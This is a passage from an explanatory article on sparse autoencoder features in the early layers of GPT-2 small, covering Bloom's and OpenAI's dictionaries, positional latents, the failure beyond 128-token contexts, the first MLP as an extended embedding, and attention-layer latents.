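# Sparse autoencoder features in the early layers of GPT-2 small

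## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what counts as an early layer of GPT-2 small?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called its dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a word or a topic. GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI published in 2019. It is a standard test case for the method because it takes little compute to run and many people have already studied its parts. Several groups have published dictionaries for it.

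In the first few layers, most features concern particular tokens, the words and word fragments into which a tokenizer splits the model's input. According to Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a fairly typical one fires on a "c" that the tokenizer has split from the front of a word. People find such features easy to interpret. This may mean that the model's early computation is simple, or only that token-level features are easy to label, whatever the model does with them. Distinguishing these explanations requires attention to what the training rewards and which vector each autoencoder takes as input.

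### The parts of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small predicts the next token of a text. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and for each one the model stores a vector of 768 numbers, called the token embedding. It also stores a vector for each of the 1,024 positions that an input can have. These vectors are called learned absolute position embeddings because their values are learned in training and depend only on the position, not on the token there. The model's starting state at each position is the sum of the token embedding and the position embedding.

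The state then passes through 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a feedforward network). Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Each layer takes a rescaled copy of the state as input and adds its output to the state, so the 768-number vector at each position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. At the end, the model compares the stream with the token embeddings, using the same matrix as at the input, to score every token in the vocabulary. That matrix holds about 39 million of the model's 124 million parameters.

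Attention is the only way one position can affect another. Before the first attention layer, the residual stream at a position depends only on the token there and its position number, so features can respond to context only after that layer.

### Superposition

A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, since two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. If only a few features are present at a time, a network can therefore give each its own direction and tolerate the slight interference. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons. The token embeddings, for example, fit 50,257 vectors into 768 dimensions. Because of superposition,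 single coordinates of the residual stream mean little, and researchers have to recover the feature directions from the activations. Sparse autoencoders can do this in toy models, where researchers know the true features beforehand and can check the results against them. That check isn't possible for GPT-2 small because its true features are unknown.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be a stream vector and $n$ the number of hidden units, or latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

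$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from $x$, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and adds a bias. ReLU then sets every negative value to zero, which gives $z$, a list of $n$ activations, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, adds up the results, and adds the offset back. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ make up the dictionary. With Bloom's 24,576 latents, the autoencoder has about 38 million parameters, about 30% as many as GPT-2 small.

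Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activation by adding the sum of all the activations times a constant $\lambda$. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but a count has no useful gradient. The decoder columns must keep a length of one, or something else must account for their length. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

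To see the effect of the penalty, suppose that only one latent accounts for a component of strength $s$ in $x$. Training then minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the best activation is $z = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. The reconstruction therefore omits components weaker than $\lambda/2$ and makes the rest too small by $\lambda/2$. Gao and colleagues checked for this shrinkage in trained autoencoders by keeping the set of active latents fixed and refitting their values. The refitted values tended to be larger in ReLU autoencoders.

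Their own preferred design avoids the penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latents at each position and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

The researcher now chooses the number of active latents directly, and the refitting shows no upward bias. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, even when three would rebuild its vector well. Gao and colleagues think this is probably suboptimal.

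Neither loss measures how $x$ affects the rest of GPT-2 small's computation. Training weights each direction by its contribution to squared error, which Braun and colleagues object may correlate poorly with the direction's importance for the model's predictions. Their end-to-end method keeps the sparsity penalty but replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, runs the rest of the model, and penalises the divergence between the resulting output probabilities and the original ones. A variant also penalises squared error at all later layers, to discourage reconstructions that produce the right output through different computations in those layers.

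### How to measure a dictionary

Variance explained compares the squared error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

Gao and colleagues report the fraction itself, which they call normalised mean squared error. Published figures do not always follow the formula. Bloom, for example, at first did not subtract the mean in the denominator, which makes the result look better than it is. After a commenter noticed, he recomputed the figure for two layers and got very similar numbers.

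The $L_0$ of a sparse autoencoder is the average number of active latents, or non-zero entries in $z$, per token. It is unrelated to layer 0.

A latent that never fires is dead and contributes nothing to the dictionary. Researchers choose how many tokens a latent must go without firing before they count it as dead. Gao and colleagues use 10 million, and Braun and colleagues use 500,000. Short tests overcount dead latents. One reader of Bloom's post checked only 8,192 tokens and found fewer live latents than Bloom had, as one would expect when many latents fire less than once in a thousand tokens.

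The remaining measure is the reconstruction loss increase, which is based on GPT-2 small's cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability it gives to the actual next token. The researcher replaces the activations at one reading point with the autoencoder's output, runs the rest of the model, and records how much the loss rises. A rise of 0.1 means the probability of the correct token falls by roughly 10% on a typical prediction. The usual figures come from testing one autoencoder at a time. Bloom had not tried several together, though he had sometimes seen an error from an early layer propagate to later ones.

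Some researchers convert the rise in loss into a percentage, with 100% for the intact model and 0% for a model whose activations at that point are all zero. This scale is far too generous for the residual stream, because zeroing the stream wrecks the model. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, trained on GPT-4, scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place had the loss of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

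A sparse autoencoder can do well on reconstruction and sparsity and still be worthless. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder could rebuild every vector perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every possible vector. Whether a description of a latent predicts where it fires must be measured separately.

### Two vectors called "layer 0"

TransformerLens, a software library for reading and editing a model's activations, gives each reading point a name that begins with "hook". It counts blocks from zero, so the first block is block 0. The first reading points follow one another as a running sum:

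```
  token embedding + position embedding
= stream before block 0            hook_resid_pre    (layer 0)
+ output of the first attention    hook_attn_out
= stream between the two layers    hook_resid_mid
+ output of the first MLP          hook_mlp_out
= stream after block 0             hook_resid_post   (layer 1)
```

The last line is the same vector as the stream before block 1. Autoencoders labelled "layer 0" can read from different points. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, a page in an online catalogue of dictionaries, lists Bloom's "layer 0" autoencoder as reading from `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, and Bloom confirms in the comments on his post that this is just the embeddings. Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* lists an OpenAI "layer 0" autoencoder as reading from `blocks.0.hook_resid_post`, one block later. A reader who takes them for the same layer could credit the embeddings with features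 that depend on earlier words, which embeddings cannot have.

From here on, layer n means the stream just before block n. Layer 0 is the embeddings alone, and layer 1 is the stream after the first attention layer and the first MLP. Bloom counts this way, as do Braun and colleagues. OpenAI's numbers for the stream after the MLP are one lower, so its "layer 8" is layer 9 here. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' remark that it lies three quarters of the way through the 12 blocks. "Early" means layers 0 to about 4, though there is no sharp boundary at 4. By that point, four attention layers and four MLPs have already added to the stream.

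### The public dictionaries

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) calls Bloom's February 2024 release the de facto reference for GPT-2 small. It has one autoencoder for each layer from 0 to 11, each with 24,576 latents, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Bloom trained each autoencoder in about three hours on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. To prevent dead (inactive) latents, he used ghost gradients, an extra loss term that trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the others miss. After publication he found a bug in his ghost gradient code, but still judged the autoencoders quite good. The remaining dead latents are mainly in the early layers.

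Bloom used the same penalty coefficient, 8 × 10⁻⁵, for every layer, which affects any comparison between them. Stream vectors grow longer with depth, and squared error grows with the square of their length, while the penalty grows only in proportion to it. Bloom therefore reasoned, following Georg Lang, that the penalty had less effect in later layers. But a commenter quotes a line of the code that divides the squared error by the length of the mean-centred activation. With that division, both terms grow in proportion to length, and the penalty would have about the same effect in every layer. It is therefore unclear whether a rise in active latents from one layer to the next reflects a weaker penalty.

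An autoencoder can also perform poorly on texts longer than those it was trained on. Bloom trained on passages of 128 tokens. When another researcher tested the layer 1 autoencoder on longer texts, the reconstruction loss was far worse than Bloom had reported, but their results agreed once both used 128 tokens. The learned position embeddings are probably the cause, because each position past the 128th adds a vector that was absent from the autoencoder's training data. A similar autoencoder for Pythia, a family of models that encodes position differently, did not have this problem.

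The autoencoders that OpenAI released in June 2024 alongside Gao and colleagues' paper use TopK. OpenAI lists five places in each block where they read activations: the attention output, the residual stream after attention, the MLP's hidden neurons, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. The list does not include the bare embeddings. Each autoencoder has either 32,768 or 131,072 latents, and the larger size has more parameters than GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of only 64 tokens and rescaled every input vector to unit length so that long vectors did not dominate the error.

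Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries on layers 2, 6 and 10, of which only layer 2 is early. They trained matched dictionaries end to end and on plain reconstruction, so comparing the two kinds can help show whether the training objective changes what a dictionary contains.

| Residual-stream set | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Sparsity | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 0 to 11 | 24,576 | penalty | OpenWebText, 300 million tokens, contexts of 128 |
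| OpenAI, after the MLP | 1 to 12 | 32,768 or 131,072 | TopK | OpenWebText according to Neuronpedia, contexts of 64 |
| Braun and colleagues | 2, 6, 10 | 46,080 | penalty | OpenWebText, about 410 million tokens, contexts of 1,024 |

Other sets include autoencoders trained on what a single layer adds to the stream. One public collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has autoencoders for the MLP outputs of all 12 blocks and for the stream before each block. Each was trained on one billion OpenWebText tokens with open-source code by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* comes with a set for the attention outputs of every block. Those autoencoders often recover more than 80% of the loss on the zero-to-intact scale. That figure is not comparable with percentages for the residual stream, because removing one attention output degrades the model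 much less than removing the whole stream.

The size of these dictionaries matters more in the early layers than elsewhere. Bloom's dictionaries have 24,576 latents each, fewer than half the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so they cannot give every token its own latent. OpenAI's larger dictionaries have enough latents to do so, with more than two for each token.

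## What does a dictionary find when its input is only the token and position embeddings?

For Bloom's layer 0 dictionary, researchers know beforehand what there is to find. Its input at each position is

$$x = t + p,$$

where $t$ is the embedding of the token and $p$ is the embedding of the position. Every latent must therefore be a function of those two things. The inputs are also few enough to list. With 50,257 tokens and the 128 positions of Bloom's training passages, there are about 6.4 million possible sums. A researcher can compute all of them and record which latents fire on each. At later layers the stream depends on all the preceding text, and nobody could list the inputs.

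### A dozen latents per token

A dictionary with 50,385 latents could have one for each token and one for each of the 128 positions, with exactly two active at a time. Bloom's dictionary has 24,576 latents, of which 80.0%, or roughly 19,700, are alive. Even if each live latent represented a single token, about 30,600 tokens would have no latent of their own. The results table in Bloom's post gives an average of 12.24 active latents per token at layer 0, so the autoencoder rebuilds a typical vector from about a dozen latents and has to reuse them across many tokens. If every token in the vocabulary activated a dozen, the average live latent would be active for about 30 tokens. This is a rough estimate, because 12.24 is an average over running text, where common tokens dominate.

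The rebuilt vectors are close to the originals, with 99.15% of the variance explained. The error vector is therefore typically about 9% as long as the variation in the originals. When Bloom puts the rebuilt vectors into GPT-2 small, the loss rises from about 3.3 to 3.32. The variance figure may be slightly too high, because Bloom's later check with the mean subtracted covered only layers 1 and 7.

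About 4,900 latents are dead, although tens of thousands of tokens lack a latent of their own. The dead latents could have represented some of those tokens, so this looks like a failure of training. A wider dictionary trained on the same input would show whether training tends to produce one latent per token when there are enough latents. OpenAI's larger dictionaries have enough, but their input is the residual stream one block later. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, a set of autoencoders for the model Gemma 2 2B, includes experimental ones for token embeddings alone, but results from another model would not answer the question for GPT-2 small.

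Bloom's post reports 5 active latents at layer 0 in its summary but 12.24 in its table. The table is more likely to be right. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who independently tested two of the dictionaries, counted 17.5 active latents at layer 1 on his first dataset and 15 on OpenWebText, compared with 14.68 in the table. His counts at layer 7 were also near Bloom's. The 5 may come from the neighbouring column, which lists a sparsity loss of 4.58 for layer 0. However, the summary also describes a rise of about 5 to 10 latents per layer, which fits a count of 5 better, since the table rises by only 2.4 from layer 0 to layer 1. Marks did not test layer 0, and Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* (2024), does not resolve the discrepancy.

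### What the shared latents group together

Neuronpedia has a page for each latent, with a list of the output tokens that the latent's decoder direction most promotes. Because GPT-2 small scores output tokens with its embedding matrix, the list at layer 0 shows, apart from some rescaling, which token embeddings have the largest dot products with the latent's direction. The table sorts the top ten tokens of two latents into forms of one word and other entries, with rounded scores:

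| Latent | Forms of one word | Other entries | Share of tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2575 | one (4.2), ones (2.8), ONE (2.2), ONES (1.6) | oned and oning (both 1.6); two, three, nine and once (all about 1.5) | 0.016% |
| 22582 | single with a leading space (3.5) and without (2.7), Single with a space (2.4) and without (2.3), singles (1.8) | lone (1.4); solitary and singular (both 1.2); multi and double (both 1.1) | 0.028% |

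On Neuronpedia's page for latent 22582, the first four entries are all versions of the word "single", but GPT-2 small has a separate token for each and starts training with no information that they are related. The model learned similar vectors for them because they occur in similar places. The next entries are an inflection ("singles"), near-synonyms ("lone", "solitary") and words for the opposite ("multi", "double"). The list for latent 2575 includes some tokens related by meaning and others related by spelling. "Two", "three" and "nine" are number words, while "oned" and "oning" are fragments of words such as "pensioned" and "positioning", which have nothing to do with the number one.

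A token can score highly for a latent without making it fire, because the encoder also has a threshold. The firing rates suggest that these latents fire on narrower groups of tokens than the lists show. Latent 2575 fires about once in 6,250 tokens, but "one" makes up two or three of every thousand words of ordinary English. The latent probably fires on "one" without a leading space, as after a hyphen or a quotation mark, while other latents fire on the more common form with a space.

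Other latents seem to cover wider groups of tokens. Neuronpedia labels latent 14492 "specific numerical values", and a label for another latent describes the word "positioning" and its variations. A language model writes these labels from example texts, and some of them can't be right at layer 0, because a latent there can't depend on the tokens before or after the current one. For example, one label for latent 22582 describes the word "single" followed by a number.

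These latents are easy to interpret because training has placed related tokens near each other in the embedding table. At this point GPT-2 small has only looked up two vectors and added them, so the latents' interpretability cannot be evidence that the model computes something simple.

### Latents for position

Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, used the short list of possible inputs to test whether the dictionary separates tokens from positions. They describe the work as an informal note on a few days' exploration. For a latent $i$ with encoder row $w_i$, the activation is

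$$f_i(t, p) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot t + w_i \cdot p + c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is a constant that combines the biases. Token and position contribute separately to the sum inside the brackets, but the ReLU can still tie them together. A latent could, for instance, fire on "one" only near the start of a passage, if neither the token nor the position were enough to lift the sum above zero alone. Chughtai and Lau's hypothesis was that no latent behaves in this way, so that

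$$f_i(t, p) = g_i(t) + h_i(p),$$

with either $g_i$ or $h_i$ equal to zero for every input.

They held the token fixed while varying the position, then did the reverse. To find the positional latents, they averaged each latent's activation over the whole vocabulary at every position and took the highest of these averages:

$$\text{position score}_i = \max_{p}\ \operatorname{mean}_{t}\ f_i(t, p).$$

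Averaging over tokens makes the score selective. A latent with an activation of 10 on a single token and zero on all others scores only 10/50,257, or about 0.0002, while a latent with an activation of 1 on every token at position 20 scores at least 1. The scores fell off quickly, and only about 50 of the 24,576 latents appeared to be positional.

The latents separated almost completely into those for tokens and those for positions. The first version of the note called the two groups "entirely disjoint", which Chughtai and Lau later softened to "(almost) entirely". This is partly because the position embeddings occupy only a few of the 768 dimensions, and those dimensions are roughly perpendicular to the ones the token embeddings use. A direction that detects tokens well therefore responds little to position. A latent for one token at one position would also help the autoencoder little, because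 it would fire only about 1/128 as often as a latent for the token alone.

Each positional latent fires over a limited range of positions, with nearly the same strength whichever token is there. Together, these ranges cover all 128 positions. Before the ReLU, each latent's activation follows roughly a sine wave across positions, and only one crest within the 128 positions rises above zero.

The sine wave probably comes from the position embeddings, which form a helix, as Yedidia (2023) reported in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*. The dot product of a fixed direction with a point moving around a helix rises and falls once per turn. According to the post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), GPT-2 small's helix makes roughly two turns. If those turns are spread over all 1,024 positions, 128 positions cover about a quarter of a turn and can contain at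 most one crest of this main wave.

Each of the first few positions has one or more latents of its own, and these fire more strongly than the latents for later positions. Later on, neighbouring positions share latents. Chughtai and Lau attribute the difference to the position embeddings, which are more spread out at the start. They argue that the sparsity penalty discourages the autoencoder from learning many nearly identical latents for later positions, where neighbouring embeddings have a very high cosine similarity.

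Chughtai and Lau plotted the latents' decoder directions alongside the position embeddings to see how the latents rebuild position, and marked each direction with the position where its latent activates most strongly. The dictionary uses about 50 directions to reconstruct 128 embeddings, so it approximates a smooth curve with a series of overlapping segments. Chughtai and Lau expect a wider dictionary to divide the curve more finely, to a degree predictable from its width, but they did not test this.

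For a fixed token, their plots show some latents that fire at every position, strongly or weakly, and fainter ones that fire only at certain positions. The 12.24 active latents therefore include some that represent only the position, and fewer than a dozen represent the token. For example, if each positional latent covered ten positions, about four would be active at a time.

Positional latents also fire far more often than token latents. One that covers two of the 128 positions is active on 1.6% of tokens, a hundred times the rate of latent 2575. Bloom classes latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens as dense and says they are generally uninterpretable. Positional latents are an exception, since "fires at positions 40 to 46" fully describes when such a latent fires. According to Bloom's training report, dense latents disappear after layer 5. Some of the dense latents in the early layers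 may be positional, though the report does not identify them.

Chughtai and Lau point out that all the positional latents can have accurate labels without those labels describing the curve on which the latents lie. Someone who read 50 labels such as "positions 40 to 46" would not learn that the embeddings form a helix, and the helix may matter to the attention layers that use them. Something similar could be true of the token latents, whose labels do not show how the embeddings of "one", "two" and "three" are arranged.

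### Why the dictionaries fail after 128 tokens

The positional latents also help explain the failure on longer texts. Marks discovered this failure when he tried to reproduce Bloom's results. At layer 1, Bloom had reported a loss of 3.33 with the autoencoder in place, but Marks measured 5.95, and then 6.45 when he switched to OpenWebText. At Marks's losses, the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 14 to 23 times lower than at Bloom's. The gap was smaller at layer 7, where Marks measured 4.29 and 4.38 against Bloom's 3.45.

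In the comments on Bloom's post, Marks said there was a 50% chance that the bug was in his own code. He suspected that Bloom had counted padding tokens, which fill short texts out to a fixed length, and that this made the loss look too good. Bloom suspected that Marks was reading activations from the wrong point, but Marks had already checked his activations against TransformerLens. Bloom then thought that the two codebases treated the decoder bias differently, but withdrew this explanation when correcting for the difference helped with only some of the dictionaries.

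Logan Riggs, another researcher, tested Bloom's autoencoders and got results similar to Bloom's up to 128 tokens, but performance dropped markedly after that. This explained why Marks, who had used passages of any length, had got different numbers. Marks reproduced Bloom's numbers once he kept to 128 tokens.

Both sets of measurements were therefore correct, and the remaining question was which to publish. Marks was undecided because the dictionaries do well on the task Bloom trained them for, but anyone who used them on ordinary documents would get bad results without warning. He suggested reporting the loss for both lengths.

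Chughtai and Lau's analysis of layer 0 shows how latents can activate on the wrong tokens at positions beyond the 128 used in training. Training adjusts each $w_i$ and $c_i$ so that a latent stays inactive on the wrong tokens at those 128 positions, but it doesn't constrain $w_i \cdot p$ for a later position such as 200. If that product is large, it raises the latent's sum for every token at position 200, and tokens that were just below the threshold now activate the latent. With thousands of latents, this can happen to many of them at once.

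The plots agree with this account. Past position 128, positional latents fire far from the positions they normally represent, so the autoencoder reconstructs late positions partly from the directions for early ones. Token latents activate steadily up to position 128 and then become noisy, and latents for absent tokens begin to fire. For example, a latent that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fires on the fragment "leep" late in a passage. The dictionary therefore lacks directions for the new position embeddings, and those embeddings also activate latents that should be silent. Together, these problems produce a larger error than if the autoencoder had returned a random vector of similar length.

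The later position embeddings differ from those the autoencoder was trained on mostly in direction. Unusually long embeddings are an unlikely cause, since Gibson (2025) measured the lengths of position embeddings in three GPT-2 models and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions.

This explanation is secure for layer 0, where only position changes when the same token appears later in a text, but less certain for layer 1, where Marks measured the failure. Stream vectors at layer 0 are about ten times shorter than at any later layer, so the original position embedding is only a small part of what the layer 1 autoencoder receives. Position still affects the latents. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* describes TopK autoencoders, trained on all 12 layers, whose average activation rises and falls with position. The pattern disappeared when the researcher set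 the position embeddings to zero or shuffled them. This shows that later layers carry information about position, but not that this information causes the large errors at layer 1. Removing the position-dependent part of the stream before it enters the autoencoder, then adding it back afterwards, would test that more directly.

Marks's own dictionary for Pythia may have avoided the problem because Pythia has no learned position embeddings, or because he trained on passages of varying length. Another commenter thought the problem requires both learned position embeddings and short training passages. If so, Braun and colleagues' dictionaries, trained at GPT-2 small's full context length, should be safer, while OpenAI's, trained on shorter passages than Bloom's, may fail at earlier positions. Chughtai and Lau suggest that training Bloom's dictionaries a little further on longer passages might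 repair them.

Neuronpedia's pages for Bloom's latents use 128-token passages, so the failure does not affect the firing rates shown there. The pages describe how a latent behaves near the start of a text. Later in a long document, the same latent may fire on something else.

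## What do the first attention and MLP layers write into the stream?

After the first block, the residual stream at each position is the sum of four vectors:

$$x^{(1)} = t + p + a + m.$$

After the first block, the stream is the sum $t + p + a + m$, where $t$ and $p$ are the token and position embeddings, $a$ is the output of the first attention layer, and $m$ is the output of the first MLP, whose input is a rescaled copy of $t + p + a$. An autoencoder trained on the stream receives only this sum. If one of its latents fires on "single", the latent's direction may come from the token embedding or from something the first block added. To find out what a layer adds, researchers train autoencoders on $a$ or $m$ alone.

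The two layers of block 0 write into the stream at layer 1, and those of block 3 into the stream at layer 4.

### The first MLP as an extended embedding

One hypothesis is that $m$ depends mostly on the current token. The first MLP would then work as a second lookup table. The embedding matrix turns a token into $t$, and the MLP would turn $t$ into a vector that is more useful to later layers.

The idea came out of work on circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the recipient when John and Mary go shopping and John gives away some milk. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how it completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) report in *Copy Suppression* that this research found the output of the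 first MLP often matters more than the embedding where a circuit depends on which token is at a position. They call the result counter-intuitive, and define a token's "effective embedding" to account for it. They compute this by passing the embedding through the first MLP with attention switched off, so that no information from other tokens is included.

McDougall and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 small still depends on the token embedding after the first MLP has added its output. They subtracted the embedding from the stream at that point and ran the model on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 OpenWebText documents. The average loss barely changed, falling from 3.047 to 3.044, even though the embedding is the vector that identifies the token. Both layers of block 0 had already read the embedding, and their outputs evidently carried enough information about the token for later layers.

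GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for input and output, which suggests why it would need a second representation. In a model with no blocks, the score for token $b$ after token $a$ would be $t_a \cdot t_b$, apart from rescaling and position, and the score for $a$ after $b$ would be the same. Such a model could not learn that "York" follows "New" far more often than "New" follows "York". Adding $m$ removes the symmetry. A token embedding also tends to have a large dot product with itself, so an embedding that stays in the stream to the end favours repeating the current token. This may be why the loss fell slightly without the embedding.

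The subtraction test supports the claim that block 0 writes the token's identity into the stream again, but it does not show that $m$ depends mostly on the current token. The effective embedding depends only on the token because its definition excludes attention, whereas in a normal forward pass the MLP also receives $a$. A direct test would compare $m$ in running text with its value for the same token when attention is off, and report how much of the variance in $m$ the token accounts for.

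### Detokenization

Many tokens are only pieces of words. At the start of a text, for example, "Amanda" becomes "Am" and "anda". Detokenization is the idea that early layers join such pieces, so that the stream at the last piece represents the whole word. Attention only reaches backwards, so the model can't use "anda" at "Am" and has to join the pieces at the last one.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used the term in 2022 for what some early neurons do in models of their own. Lad and colleagues took up the subject in GPT-2 in 2024, and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) follows them in the choice of model. Its method is to study the weights of the first attention layer without running the model on any text. This is feasible because the layer's input is only $t + p$. Each attention head computes a score for how strongly position $i$ should read from position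 $j$. If $A$ is the matrix that the head has learned for this, then apart from rescaling and biases the score is

$$(t_i + p_i)^\top A\,(t_j + p_j) = t_i^\top A\,t_j + t_i^\top A\,p_j + p_i^\top A\,t_j + p_i^\top A\,p_j.$$

A head could connect "anda" to "Am" in two ways. If $t_i^\top A\,t_j$ is large for this pair, the head has learned something about these particular tokens. If $p_i^\top A\,p_j$ is large for neighbouring positions, the head attends to the previous token whatever it is, and later computation has to join the two tokens.

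Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example that looks like detokenization in GPT-2 small. They traced the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She" and found that the model attends from "She" back to "anda". Two latents from Bloom's layer 3 dictionary contribute at that position. One fires most strongly on names ending in "anda", and the other fires most strongly on "Amanda" and promotes surnames as the next token. A latent for "Amanda" has to use information from "Am", so the stream at layer 3 seems to represent both the piece and the whole name. This is only one prompt, and the trace does not show which of the first three blocks joined the pieces.

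### What the early attention heads write

Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, each with its own attention pattern and 64-number output. For each of the 12 layers, Kissane and colleagues joined the heads' outputs into a vector of 768 numbers and trained an autoencoder on it. In the model, a linear map then mixes the heads and writes the result into the stream. Because the researchers used the vector from before this map, they could tell which numbers came from which head.

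A latent's decoder direction $d_i$ divides into 12 slices in the same way. The share of latent $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of that head's slice, divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}.$$

A latent that drew equally on every head in its block would have a share of about 8% for each head. One of the researchers inspected the ten latents with the largest shares for each of the 144 heads, for a total of 1,440 inspections, including 480 for blocks 0 to 3.

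The inspection used texts on which the latent fires, the output tokens it promotes, and the earlier tokens that activate it. The contributions of those earlier tokens can be calculated exactly. Before the ReLU, a latent's activation is a bias plus a sum of contributions from the heads, and each head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions. If the attention weights are held fixed, this sum therefore splits into one contribution from each earlier token.

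The table lists some of what the inspection found in the first four attention layers. Head 0.5 is head 5 in block 0.

| Block | Examples of latents | Heads with a recognisable role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "of"; whatever follows "S"; topics such as cars or solar power | 0.1: "of" (top six latents); 0.5: repeated tokens (nine of ten); 0.9: long-range context, such as headlines and lists |
| 1 | Roman numerals; whatever follows "L"; nouns such as "refugee" | 1.5: succession or pairs; 1.8: long-range context |
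| 2 | short phrases such as "never been"; courts, media and government | 2.0 and 2.3: short phrases; 2.9: an entity followed by what it did |
| 3 | fragments such as "world's X"; one- and two-token features | 3.0: repeated tokens (eight of ten); 3.11: order or extremity |

Kissane and colleagues describe these layers as mainly syntactic, with single-token and bigram features first, then features for specific verbs and fragments of names. Some features track context over short or long distances. From block 4 onwards, the researchers find more complex grammatical patterns alongside single-token and bigram features.

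An attention head can move information from other positions, but it can also attend to its own position and write a transformed copy of the current token. This can produce single-token features, so the first attention layer may contribute to the extended embedding too.

"Bigram" is also used loosely here, since a bigram latent need not be specific to one pair of tokens. Latent 13775 in block 2, for instance, is an "I follow Dave" latent that fires on the start of "Schreiber", "Grohl" and "Chappelle" when they come after "Dave". It records the previous token and seems to fire on many current tokens. To represent a specific pair, such as "Dave" followed by "Grohl", the model must also use the current token. One would expect an MLP to combine the two, and Kissane and colleagues say the same about longer fixed phrases, but they found an attention latent in block 9 that completes phrases like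 "two and a half". Attention can combine the tokens without an MLP because its scores depend on both.

The "Dave" latent also shows a weakness of sorting latents by head. Its largest share is 18%, for head 2.2, and two other heads have 17% and 14%. A latent spread across heads like this is unlikely to reach any head's top ten. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses behaviour that several heads produce together, and that ten latents may show only a head's most obvious role. The length of a slice is also only a rough guide to what reaches the stream, because the linear map that follows can stretch one head's output and shrink another's. "Mainly single-token and bigram" therefore describes the latents that belong most clearly to one head, not everything the layer writes.

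Two attention heads in block 0 matter for the extended-embedding hypothesis because they give the first MLP information from beyond the current token and its immediate neighbours. Head 0.5 signals whether the current token has occurred before, possibly many positions earlier, and head 0.9 tracks long-range context. The MLP may still respond mostly to the current token.

### How interpretable the attention latents are, layer by layer

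In a separate check, two of the authors examined a random sample of 30 live latents from each layer. They called a latent interpretable if it showed a clear pattern in all of its 20 strongest examples and in weaker ones.

| Attention layer | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Interpretable latents, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 3 | 99% | 29 |
| Block 1 | 20 | 78% | 26 |
| Block 2 | 16 | 90% | 29 |
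| Block 3 | 15 | 84% | 23 |
| Block 4 | 15 | 88% | 29 |

The raters found 136 of 150 latents (91%) interpretable in these five layers, compared with 72% in the other seven. Differences between neighbouring layers are less reliable, since a result of 23 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 90%. The raters left out dead latents, which make up 13% of the dictionary in block 0 and 49% in block 1. The published results don't break down the interpretable latents into single-token, bigram and context features.

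The 99% for block 0 overstates how well the autoencoder works. When Kissane and colleagues put it into the model for the John-and-Mary task, the model's preference for the correct name dropped noticeably, while the autoencoders for blocks 1 to 6 left it roughly unchanged. An autoencoder with three active latents per token can evidently work well on average text and still lose information that a particular task needs. The zero-to-intact scale also inflates the figure if removing the first attention layer's output greatly damages the model.

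### Dictionaries for the early MLPs

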